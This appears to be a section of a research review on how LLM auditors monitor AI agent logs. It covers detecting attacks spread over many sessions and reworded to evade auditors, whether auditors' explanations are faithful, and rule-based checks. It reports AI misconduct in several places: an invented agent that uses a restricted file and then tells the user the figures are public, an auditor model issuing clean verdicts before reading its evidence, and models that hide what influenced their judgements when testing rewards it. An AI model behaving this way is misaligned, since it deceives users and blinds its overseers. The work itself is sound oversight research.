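*The Oversight Gap* included a test in which a single log contained no information about whether the run was harmful. The auditors were right 49.6% to 50.3% of the time, regardless of the log's length. They could do better only when given a pair of logs and a rule to apply to them.

The Hugging Face break-in was a real case of harm spread over many logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff took part in the investigation, reports more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents.

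*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three auditors for detecting attacks that a user spreads over many sessions with an agent. The first read each session separately and flagged the whole set if any session looked harmful. The second read all the sessions together. The third read only the 50 messages that a ranking program had rated most surprising. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and read the user's messages, not the agent's tool calls, so the results apply only indirectly to execution logs.

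The test included 26 attacks, 14 plainly harmless cases and 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks. In a second version, another model reworded the sessions the first auditor had flagged, so that they looked like authorised work.

| The auditor read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, plain cases | False alarms, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
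| All sessions together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading all the sessions together had mixed results. After the rewording, no single session looked harmful to the first auditor in 12 attacks, and the second auditor caught five of these. But it missed six attacks that the first had caught, apparently because the few suspicious sessions were lost among many that looked routine. The longest case filled only about 15% of the model's context window, so the auditor had room for every message.

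Selecting 50 messages worked best on the reworded attacks, probably because, as with a ledger, the judging model has less irrelevant material to read. But the advantage is uncertain, because the second and third auditors disagreed about only eight reworded attacks. The third was right about seven of them, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the two were equally good. Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, warns that the numbers are only directional. The cases were synthetic, and the same company's models served as auditors and did the rewording.

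The false alarms are also far too frequent for settings where harm is rare. The third auditor flagged 3 of 28 harmless cases, or 11%. At that rate, if one case in 1,000 were an attack and the auditor caught 73% of attacks, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Its lack of false alarms on the 14 plain harmless cases is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because an auditor with a true rate of 19% would also raise none about one time in twenty.

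### What a published error rate must state

Published results should include the share of test runs that were harmful, because accuracy and the share of flags that are correct cannot be interpreted without it. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Readers can use the formula above to apply the true-positive and false-positive rates to a rarer harm, provided the runs are similar.

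Error rates should be broken down by log length, with the number of runs at each length. An average over mostly short logs is almost no help in predicting the error rate on a log of 500,000 tokens. The error rate also depends on where in the log the harmful action occurs.

The mix of tasks and harms can change a result just as much. Suppose an auditor misses 10% of permission breaches and 60% of specification gaming. If four-fifths of the harmful runs are permission breaches and the rest are specification gaming, it misses 20% overall. If the proportions are reversed, it misses 50%. Results on harmless runs also need to be broken down by type, as Azarafrooz's separate counts for plain and hard cases show.

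Finally, both error rates must come from the same stated threshold, and the report should explain how it treats runs for which the auditor gives no usable score. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns these runs a 5 on its scale from 1 to 10, so a run the auditor refuses to score is flagged at a threshold of 5 but cleared at a threshold of 6. If an auditor refuses as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, this difference could change most of the results.

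## Whether the explanation matches the log

A reviewer who has to clear a flag will probably read the auditor's explanation first, and may stop there if it sounds convincing. To check that the explanation is faithful to the log, the reviewer has to compare each claim with the records. A complete check also covers omissions, because even true claims can mislead when the auditor leaves out a record that would change the reviewer's mind. Checking whether the explanation is faithful to the score requires a different kind of test.

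### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Suppose an auditor flags the invented seven-record log and gives this explanation:

> The agent used a file that the user's instructions ruled out (records 1, 5 and 6). It had already seen that the file was marked "not for publication" when it decided to look for another route (records 3 to 5).

The checker first splits the explanation into claims, here one per sentence. A claim has to be specific enough for a record to contradict it, which rules out remarks such as "the agent behaved recklessly". *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' actions, adopts a strict version of this rule and normally credits only claims that have passed a test they could have failed. The checker then looks up the records that each claim cites.

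| Check | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited records exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they contain the quoted words? | No quotation | Yes, in record 5 |
| Do they support the claim? | Yes | No |

The first claim needs all three of its records because record 1 contains the restriction, record 5 the mark on the file, and record 6 the agent's use of the figures. The second claim is false, even though its quotation is genuine. In record 4 the agent decided to look for another route, but the words "not for publication" first appeared in record 5, in the site's answer to the second request. The error makes the agent look as if it had knowingly set out to get a restricted file.

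To find omissions, the checker has to work from the records to the explanation. The auditor cited every record except 2 and 7. Record 2 is a routine page visit, but in record 7 the agent told the user that all the figures were public. Someone who read only the explanation would learn that the agent had broken its instructions, but not that it had misled the user.

The log neither supports nor refutes some claims. If the auditor had added that the agent meant to deceive the user, record 7 would show that the agent's statement was false but not why the agent made it. The auditor should drop such a claim or present it as a guess.

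The checker also has to confirm that a record cited as proof of an action is a real tool call. *OmniStepBench* (2026) describes a model that had to save its answer in a file. The model put the correct answer inside text that looked like a command to write the file, but no such command ran. An LLM judge overlooked the missing file and gave full marks. If an explanation cited this text as proof that the file was saved, a simple search would find the quotation in the log and miss the error.

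Citations make it quicker to check an explanation against the log, and some auditing systems already require them. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), the auditor cites the records behind its verdict, and the software saves the citations and explanation together as an incident report. *LEDGER* (2026) links claims to their evidence in a graph.

### Real quotations that prove too little

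The clearest figures on how often a genuine quotation fails to support its claim come from medical questions, not agent logs. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The highest rate of full support was 78.3%, from GPT-5 mini.

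The most common fault was adding a detail that the quotation did not support. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted did not mention the week. Overstatement was less common, accounting for 40 of the model's 401 shortfalls. An auditor would overstate the log if it described the refusal in record 3 as a ban.

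Most of the extra details had support in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When another model searched those sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The equivalent in an audit would be an explanation that is faithful to the log but cites too few records. A reviewer can fix that by searching the log, although it takes time, but searching can't fix a claim that the log does not support. A checker should therefore report missing citations separately from unsupported claims.

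### Writing the explanation from a checked report

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) try to prevent false claims by building a structured report before any prose is written. Their software divides the log into steps and separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements. For each requirement at each step, it then proposes answers to two questions: does the agent's next action treat the requirement as met, and does the log contain evidence that it is met?

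Every "yes" answer must cite specific records. A program discards any answer that cites records that don't exist or are the wrong kind, then compares the remaining answers using fixed rules. The model writes the explanation from the resulting report, without going back to the log.

In the invented log, all figures must come from public pages. The agent treats this requirement as met in record 7, but no record shows that it was, so the report would label the requirement "ungrounded". The report would use the same label if the log merely lacked evidence, so readers couldn't tell from the label that record 5 contradicts the agent.

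A more serious weakness for auditing is that the scheme can count the agent's own reasoning as evidence. If the agent had written in its reasoning that the figures were public, the report could label the requirement "self grounded", which the scheme treats as a match between behaviour and evidence. Anyone auditing a possibly dishonest agent would have to treat that label as a warning.

The tests used 548 logs from three question-answering agents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote explanations in three ways: from the checked report, from a report with the same structure that it had filled in all at once, and directly from the log. People assessed the results for 32 logs from 12 questions. For each of these logs, one person also built a reference report by hand.

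The checked reports reproduced 81.6% of the reference entries on average, and the one-step reports only 6.1%. The measure exaggerates the difference, because one mistake makes a whole entry wrong. If each entry had five parts and mistakes were independent, getting each part right 96% of the time would give a score of about 82%, and getting each part right 57% of the time would give about 6%.

The table shows how people rated the explanations. An explanation counts as "unfaithful" only if the rater disagreed outright that it was faithful to the log, so the other explanations include some that were only partly faithful.

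| Explanation written from | Explanations rated | Unfaithful to the log | Complete | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked report | 32 | 0% | 94% | 97% |
| One-step report | 31 | 13% | 48% | 55% |
| The log directly | 26 | 46% | 73% | 31% |

The one-step reports matched almost none of the reference entries, yet only four of the 31 explanations based on them were unfaithful. The exact-match score is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. On the three-point faithfulness scale, explanations from the checked report scored an average of 1.11 points higher than those from the log and 0.52 points higher than those from the one-step report. This suggests that roughly half of the gain over the log came from using a report and half from checking it.

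The direct method also failed to produce an explanation for 99 of the 548 logs, even with 20 attempts at each, partly because some logs exceeded the limit of the free service the researchers used. The checked method produced one for every log. But all of these agents were answering ordinary questions, so the checked method still needs to be tested on agents that did harm or tried to hide it.

### What a program can check

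Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested auditors' findings by mechanically checking their citations. They simulated companies in which several agents share the work and can break a rule together. For instance, each agent might grant a customer a credit that is permitted on its own, but the total exceeds a shared limit. Each of 100 evidence bundles held the log of one run and the company's policies, documents and permissions. In 44 of the runs, the agents made the mistake that the researchers had designed the simulation to provoke.

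The auditor had to return a structured report. For each finding, it had to state where the agents' work went wrong, the first abnormal step and the consequence, and give at least one quotation with its step number. A citation "resolves" if the step exists and contains the quotation word for word. A program rejected any report with a citation that did not resolve. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also audited the same bundles using a short prompt for free text.

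| Auditor | Valid reports | Flagged, of 44 runs with the mistake | Flagged, of 56 other runs | Findings whose citations resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 (98.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 (97.6%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 (95.9%) |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 97 | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 (75.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | Not applicable | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 (48.3%) |

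Ma and colleagues credit the structured format with the jump from 48.3% to 98.8%. The free-text auditor's main fault was omitting the source of its evidence. Only 46 of its 87 findings tied their evidence to identifiable steps, and 42 of those 46 resolved. The structured auditor also had extra tools and could validate its report before submitting it, so the format may not explain the whole jump. The format let readers look up the evidence, but it did little to help find the planned mistakes, since the free-text auditor flagged almost all of them too.

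A citation that resolves shows that the quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the finding or that the auditor mentioned everything important. The false claim about the seven-record log would pass this check, because "not for publication" appears in record 5. The same limits apply to a further test on 100 logs from other researchers' agents. All 95 pieces of evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cited resolved, but Ma and colleagues did not compare its findings with any reference labels, so the test cannot show how many failures the model missed.

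The researchers did assess support separately for the simulated companies. GPT-5 mini reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's findings on the 56 other runs and accepted all 37. When the researchers repeated the audit with fewer tools, GPT-5 mini accepted all 35 findings in one version and all 38 in another. Because it rejected none, its reviews provide little evidence of whether the findings were supported, though all of them may have been. The researchers also read 30 findings from a later set of runs themselves and judged that 28 described a real problem. This is somewhat better evidence, although they were assessing their own system.

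Not all of the flags on the 56 other runs are false alarms. In one of those runs, a reply from the human resources (HR) agent reached the assistant as a fragment, and the assistant told an employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team. The researchers had planned a different mistake, but the auditor was right to report this one.

An auditor can return a correctly formatted report without waiting to see the evidence. Grok 4.20 Reasoning's log shows that it issued commands to inspect the evidence, waited less than a second, and returned clean verdicts before the output arrived. The program had no citations to reject, because a clean report must include a reason but has no findings. Operators therefore need to log the auditor as well as the agent, so that they can automatically reject any verdict that came before the output of the auditor's inspection commands.

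### Letting a model judge the support

A program that matches quotations cannot tell whether a record supports a claim, so researchers often use another language model to check this. If the auditor misreads a record, a checker built on the same model may misread it in the same way and approve the explanation. Using a model from another company only partly solves this problem, because Kohli found that such models also share many mistakes.

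Researchers usually defend model judges by showing that they agree with people. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with two of the researchers on 70 cases. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one researcher and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the 0.85 between the two researchers. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges agreed with people on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims.

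*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a less reassuring comparison. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with the model on only 69%. In 85% of the disagreements, the model called a claim fully supported and the researcher did not. This is the more dangerous error in an audit because it lets unsupported claims through. Unclear claims from one system caused some of the disagreement, and agreement rose to 75% without them.

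Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared how people and GPT-4o, now an old model, graded citations for support on a three-grade scale. Their grades matched on 56% of 6,742 citations. On another 4,165, where people saw the model's grade first, 72% matched, perhaps because seeing that grade influenced them.

People made mistakes too, such as overlooking a statement in the middle of a passage. Another person regraded 537 of the disputed citations and agreed with GPT-4o on about half of them and with the original human grader on about a third. But Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, agreed with GPT-4o even more closely. On the citations that people had first graded unaided, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the independent person. The two models therefore probably shared some mistakes, which is consistent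 with the objection.

The reply is still fairly convincing when the question is only whether a record supports a claim. Zhang and Thakur both gave their judges one claim and a short quotation or passage, and a checker given record 5 and a claim about it has a similar job. Anyone who relies on such a checker should first compare its judgments with people's on similar logs. The reply is much weaker for omissions, because the checker has to read the whole log to find record 7, and the auditor may have just done that badly.

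Vineis and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their judge, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, caught only nine of the 25 explanations that people found incomplete. It did better on faithfulness, where it could compare each explanation with the checked report. It caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people called unfaithful to the log, but the published percentages imply that it also rejected 20 of the 70 that people accepted, a false-positive rate of 29%.

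Of those 20 explanations, 19 came from the two rival methods. The judge accepted 31 of the 32 explanations written from the checked report, as expected, because it compared each one with that same report. A judge that uses the report as its reference cannot catch errors carried over from the report into the explanation. To find those, someone has to compare the explanation with the log itself, as the human raters did for 32 of the 548 logs.

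## Whether the explanation gives the real reason for the score

An explanation can describe the log accurately without giving the real reason for the score. An auditor might flag the invented seven-record log because of the refusal in record 3, but cite the restricted file in its explanation. It would then also flag harmless agents whose requests a site had refused, and miss an agent that got a restricted file without being refused. A company that relied on the explanation would not expect either mistake.

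### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) traces the term "faithful" back to 1985 and criticizes researchers for still confusing the two qualities. Its example is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

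Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Even an explanation that helps its readers may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, but the highlights would have no connection with how the system works.

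Later research found much the same problem in models' written reasoning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) summarises two well-known results. Turpin and colleagues showed that step-by-step reasoning can systematically misrepresent why a model chose its answer. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it.

Models that judge texts also give reasons that leave out what influenced their choices. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models, all now old, choose the better of two answers or two stories and give a reason. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. A model that judged only the texts would make the same choice both times. In the table, "shift" is how much the swap changed the rate at which the model chose the first text, in percentage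 points. A positive shift means the model favoured the first label named in the row.

| Labels | Texts | Model | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| New or old | Answers | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Answers | Qwen3 235B | −3 | 46% |

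Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 choices between stories, but the model never mentioned the dates in its reasons. The last row may show the opposite fault, because a model often mentioned a label that made almost no difference, though perhaps sometimes only to dismiss it. Agent logs also contain details irrelevant to harm, such as a customer's name, and an auditor's score could depend on one of these without the auditor mentioning it in the explanation.

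An explanation can also change while the verdict stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models by having them compare summaries with and without labels that attributed each summary to a language model or an older type of program. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations used wording that suited the labels, as did 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's and at most about 10% of each other model's. These figures are rough because a program compared the wording and nobody checked its results against human judgement.

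Tapwal and colleagues got better results by making the models commit to their evidence first. Each model wrote notes with quotations, could not change them afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, models using this procedure changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for models that answered directly. Ties may explain part of the difference. Most of the pairs were paraphrases of the same summary, and the procedure led the models to correctly call most of them equal, which left the labels little to influence.

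Writing the reasons before the verdict lets them influence it but does not guarantee that they will. *HazardAuditor* (2026) describes an auditor for agents that operate computers, which learns to write in this order. In the tests by Tapwal and colleagues, padding a summary with redundant text shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 points when the models answered directly, 9 to 14 points when they first reasoned through set criteria, and at most 2 points when they worked from fixed notes. The two-stage audit with a ledger has a similar advantage to fixed notes because the second model's score can depend only on what is in the ledger, though its explanation could still name the wrong line.

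### Three tests

A tester can check whether an explanation gives the real reason for a score by changing the log and seeing whether the score changes as it should. Let L be the whole log, E the records the explanation cites, and s the auditor's risk score.

- The sufficiency test gives the auditor only the cited records. The explanation passes if the verdict stays the same, so s(L) − s(E) should be small.
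- The necessity test gives the auditor everything except the cited records. The explanation passes if the verdict changes, so s(L) − s(L without E) should be large.
- The edit test changes one detail in a record. The tester first works out from the explanation which way the score should move, then checks whether s(edited L) − s(L) has the expected sign and a reasonable size.

The table applies these tests to two invented auditors, C and D. Each gives a score, which is the probability that the agent overstepped its instructions, and flags a run if the score is 0.5 or above. Both explain that the agent used a restricted file against the user's instructions, and cite records 1, 5 and 6. Auditor C's score does depend on those records, but auditor D's depends on the refusal in record 3.

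| What the auditor reads | Auditor C | Auditor D |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only records 1, 5 and 6 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Everything except records 1, 5 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| The whole log, with the file marked "for public use" | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Auditor C's explanation passes all three tests, while auditor D's fails them all despite containing the same words. But the tests don't show what auditor D reacted to. To find that out, the tester would have to alter record 3, which the explanation never mentions.

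The edit test needs a fair way to decide what the explanation implies. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model reads the original question and the first model's answer and explanation, then predicts the first model's answer to an edited question. For auditor D, the second model would probably predict a lower score once the mark was removed from the file, and it would be wrong. The tester should also collect predictions made without the explanation, because a model might guess that a log with a public file is less risky whatever the auditor had written. The explanation should get credit only for making the predictions more accurate than these.

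### When the tests mislead

An explanation that cites all seven records passes the sufficiency test automatically. It would probably pass the necessity test too, because removing every record leaves nothing to flag. Passing both tests therefore means little unless the explanation cites only a small part of the log.

Redundant evidence causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent also names the file it copies from, "restricted-spending.csv", in record 6. The auditor's explanation cites only the mark in record 5 as evidence that the file was restricted.

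| Detail removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| The mark in record 5 | 0.88 |
| The file name in record 6 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Either detail is enough for this auditor, so removing the mark barely changes the score, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the auditor had ignored it. The score of 0.87 shows that the mark is sufficient, and the score of 0.20 shows that the auditor needs at least one of the two details. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is false here. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about the inner workings of models, where changing one component may be sufficient to alter an answer even if that component is not necessary.

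Removing details in groups would reveal the redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly. A log of 100 records has 4,950 pairs. Apollo Research paid roughly $0.42 per reading with Opus 4.8, and at that price testing every pair would cost about $2,000.

Deleting records can also produce a log unlike any real one. Without record 5, the log would show the agent entering figures it had never obtained, and an auditor might find that suspicious in itself. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal for this reason and instead uses changes such as substituting a different tool result. Replacing the marked file with an unmarked one would keep the edited log coherent.

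Even well-designed tests may disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. An auditor could apply this by reporting the share of explanations that pass each test, separately for each type of harm.

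### Attack detectors for industrial control systems

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, April 2026) applied all three tests to GPT-4o, using network traffic rather than agent logs. The messages use Modbus, a protocol that carries measurements and commands in power grids. The study turned each message into a short string of tokens for its direction, function code, unit, length, timing and any error. GPT-4o then labelled the message "normal" or "critical", and was right about 98% of the time on each of two datasets.

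A separate call to GPT-4o wrote the explanation after the label was fixed, so the explanation could not have influenced the label. This second call received the message and the label, and had to copy the tokens that supported the label and suggest one edit that would reverse it. Its explanation was in effect a guess at why the first call had chosen the label. To test the guess, Kong and colleagues sent altered messages back to the classifier.

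| Test | What counts as a pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Same label, confidence no lower | 95.6% |
| Necessity, all messages | Label changes | 73.2% |
| Necessity, "critical" messages | Label changes | 95.3% |
| Necessity, "normal" messages | Label changes | 44.2% |
| Suggested edit | Label changes | 23.4% |

The explanations for normal messages may have been faithful despite the low pass rate. A message may be normal because nothing in it looks dangerous, and removing harmless tokens doesn't add danger. An auditor that clears an agent's run has the same difficulty, since no single record shows that the agent did nothing wrong. Necessity tests are therefore better suited to flags than to clearances.

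The high rates for critical messages are encouraging, but the messages were so short that keeping two or three tokens preserves much of a message and removing them destroys much of it. Confidence fell by an average of 0.084 when Kong and colleagues removed one cited token and by 0.200 when they removed three. They report no comparison with removing the same number of uncited tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depended on which tokens the explanation cited. The sample may also have been small, since the sufficiency and necessity percentages would fit 298 messages, 169 of them critical.

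The suggested edits usually failed to reverse the label. GPT-4o may have misidentified what the classifier relied on, or several tokens may have supported the label, so changing one was not enough. Kong and colleagues treat this test as a diagnostic, not a main result.

They also interpret only the direction of a change in confidence, not its size. The confidence is an uncalibrated number that GPT-4o writes next to its label. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 suggests that the evidence became weaker, but not that the probability of an attack fell by 15 points. Removing the cited tokens reversed 95% of critical labels, yet average confidence fell by only 0.18. If the number measured the probability of an attack, it should have fallen much further with so many reversals. It probably measures confidence in whichever label the model chose, so comparing it before and after a reversal compares confidence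 in opposite answers.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applied similar tests to alerts about possible money laundering. Explanations based only on retrieved documents scored 0.57 on evidence removal, and 41% of their suggested changes reversed the decision. Checking explanations against altered cases raised these figures to 0.76 and 58%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the checks resemble the tests used to measure it.

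### The missing tests on agent logs

No published study appears to have run these tests on explanations by LLM auditors of agent logs. The closest is *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), which tests models that judge simulated runs from images and text. The researchers compared each successful run with a version that lacked some early evidence, and with another in which a change to the simulated world made the same actions fail. These removal and edit tests cover only the judge's verdict and not its explanation.

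*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested how an agent responds to altered explanations. When irrelevant text replaced a safety system's warnings, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.46 points higher on safety but 10.49 points lower on task completion. So safer behavior after a warning is poor evidence that the warning named the real danger. The experiment also does not show whether the original warnings gave the safety system's own reasons.

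Existing auditors produce the output these tests need. The auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* labels an agent's behaviour benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the supporting records, which a tester could keep, remove or edit. The pass rates for Modbus messages are a poor guide to how well this auditor would do on the tests, because an agent's log is much longer, its records depend on one another, and it may well contain several signs of the same harm.

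### Testing what the explanation leaves out

A company that can run only a few tests per log has to choose which records to alter. If it alters only the records the auditor cited, it cannot detect an influence that the auditor left out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows that testing only cited records can also reward a model for leaving influences out.

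In their scheme, a model answers a question and then rates how much each factor in the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. A factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that changing it changes the answer. The tester estimates this from n edits and penalises the model by the squared difference between its rating p and the estimate. On average,

penalty per test = (p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

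The last term is noise from using only a few edits. It penalizes even an honest model, with p = Δ, whenever the tester checks a factor whose influence is neither 0 nor 1. If the tester chooses which factors to check in proportion to their ratings, a model can avoid every penalty by rating them all 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose setting aside a share α of the tests for factors chosen regardless of the ratings. With k tests and m factors, the expected number of tests of factor j is

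α · k/m + (1 − α) · k · p_j/(sum of all ratings)

If all the ratings are 0, the second part is also 0. The table shows this calculation for two details of the invented log, the user's restriction and the mark on the file. Each has a true influence of 0.9, and the tester can run only one test of three edits.

| Tests made regardless of ratings | Ratings | Expected tests | Penalty per test | Expected penalty |
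|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.084 |

Without the 10%, the auditor does best by hiding both influences. Adding it makes honesty the better choice and doesn't increase the number of tests. Rewarding the model for each rated factor that the tester checks would not solve the problem, because the model could then gain by exaggerating factors that had no influence.

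The researchers measured real influences for three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. They used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering social bias, school mathematics, questions that require several documents, and yes-or-no reasoning. They then calculated which ratings would give a perfectly calculating agent the best score.

| Which factors get tested | Factors rated truthfully |
|---|---|
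| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% |
| In proportion, with a bonus | 36.5% |
| 10% regardless of the ratings | About 98% |
| All regardless of the ratings | 100% |

The 63.1% probably makes the first rule look better than it is. With the bonus, the agent exaggerated exactly 63.1% of factors, which suggests that this share of factors had no influence. A rating of 0 is truthful for those factors, so the agent may have hidden every factor that mattered under the first rule.

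Real models followed the incentive when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible set of ratings. The models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully as the rule changed. When the models had only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful ratings much less often. In repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction, but less strongly. An ordinary auditor therefore probably doesn't hide influences to avoid tests. The risk would be greater if a developer used the test results to train the auditor.

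Testing unmentioned factors is useful even if the model has no incentive to mislead. When the models rated factors without such an incentive, their average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.965 in mathematics but 0.458 in yes-or-no reasoning. In one of the social-bias questions, Helen did badly on the mathematical part of an interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and rated the influence of gender as 0, but swapping the genders changed its answer. A tester who checked only the factors it had rated above 0 would have missed this.

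The 10% share may be too small for agent logs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive the lowest share at which honest ratings beat rating everything 0, which depends on the factors. If both influences in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the share would have to exceed 25%. In a log of 100 records where only one matters, with an influence of 0.9, the share would have to exceed 79%, because tests spread evenly over the records rarely reach the important one. Testing the same log as five groups of records would lower the threshold to about 16%. The researchers also suggest testing factors already known to matter for safety more often. In an agent's log, these might be the user's restrictions, refusals and marks on files.

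## Checks by fixed rules and by provenance

Part of an audit does not require a model's judgement. A rule check is a fixed test on the records that gives the same answer each time, and the weighted rules described earlier are one example.

The simplest rules examine one record at a time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes typical ones, such as refusing any payment above a set amount or restricting an agent to a list of tools for its task. In the invented seven-record log, a program could search every record for the words "not for publication" and flag record 5. The search takes very little computing, but it would miss a file marked "internal use only". A rule that flagged every refusal would catch record 3, but it would also flag every harmless agent that tried to open a locked page. No single-record rule could sensibly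 flag record 6 or 7, because copying figures and calling them public are both fine unless the figures came from the wrong source.

### Rules about the order of events

Consider the rule "after a refusal, the agent must not request the same resource again without approval". Linear temporal logic, a standard language for checking software and hardware, can state it exactly. For one particular file, the rule is

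□(refused → ○(¬requested W approved))

Here □ means "at every record", → means "if the first, then the second", ○ means "starting at the next record" and ¬ means "not". "a W b" means that a must stay true until b becomes true, which may never happen. The ○ is necessary because record 3 contains both the request and the refusal, so without it the refused request would itself break the rule.

A program can apply the rule by progression, which means rewriting it after each record as a condition on the records still to come. Let "the ban" stand for ¬requested W approved. At each record, the ban becomes

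approved now, or (not requested now, and the ban continues)

| Record | Facts about the file | What the remaining records must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The rule | Undecided |
| 2 | None | The rule | Undecided |
| 3 | Requested, refused | The rule and the ban | Undecided |
| 4 | None | The rule and the ban | Undecided |
| 5 | Requested | Nothing could satisfy it | Violated |
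| 6 and 7 | None | Nothing could satisfy it | Violated |

In record 2, the agent opens a different page, so it has not yet requested the file. In record 5, it requests the file without approval, so both halves of the rewritten ban are false. The program needs only the request, not the site's response, so a blocking audit could use this rule to stop the agent before the file arrives, which the search for "not for publication" would be too late to do.

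The agent can break this rule at any point, but the program can confirm that the agent obeyed it only when the run ends, since another request might follow. For other rules, the program cannot confirm a violation until the run ends. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example that every search must eventually lead to a citation. In an unfinished log, the citation might still come, so the paper leaves such rules to an audit after the run. Some rules need a more expressive language. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that simple temporal logic cannot express a limit on an error rate over a rolling window, because it cannot count.

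A more practical problem is deciding what counts as "the same resource". A program that compares web addresses would miss the second request if the agent found the file at another address. A person or a model has to recognise that both requests were for the same file.

### A model for the facts, a program for the rule

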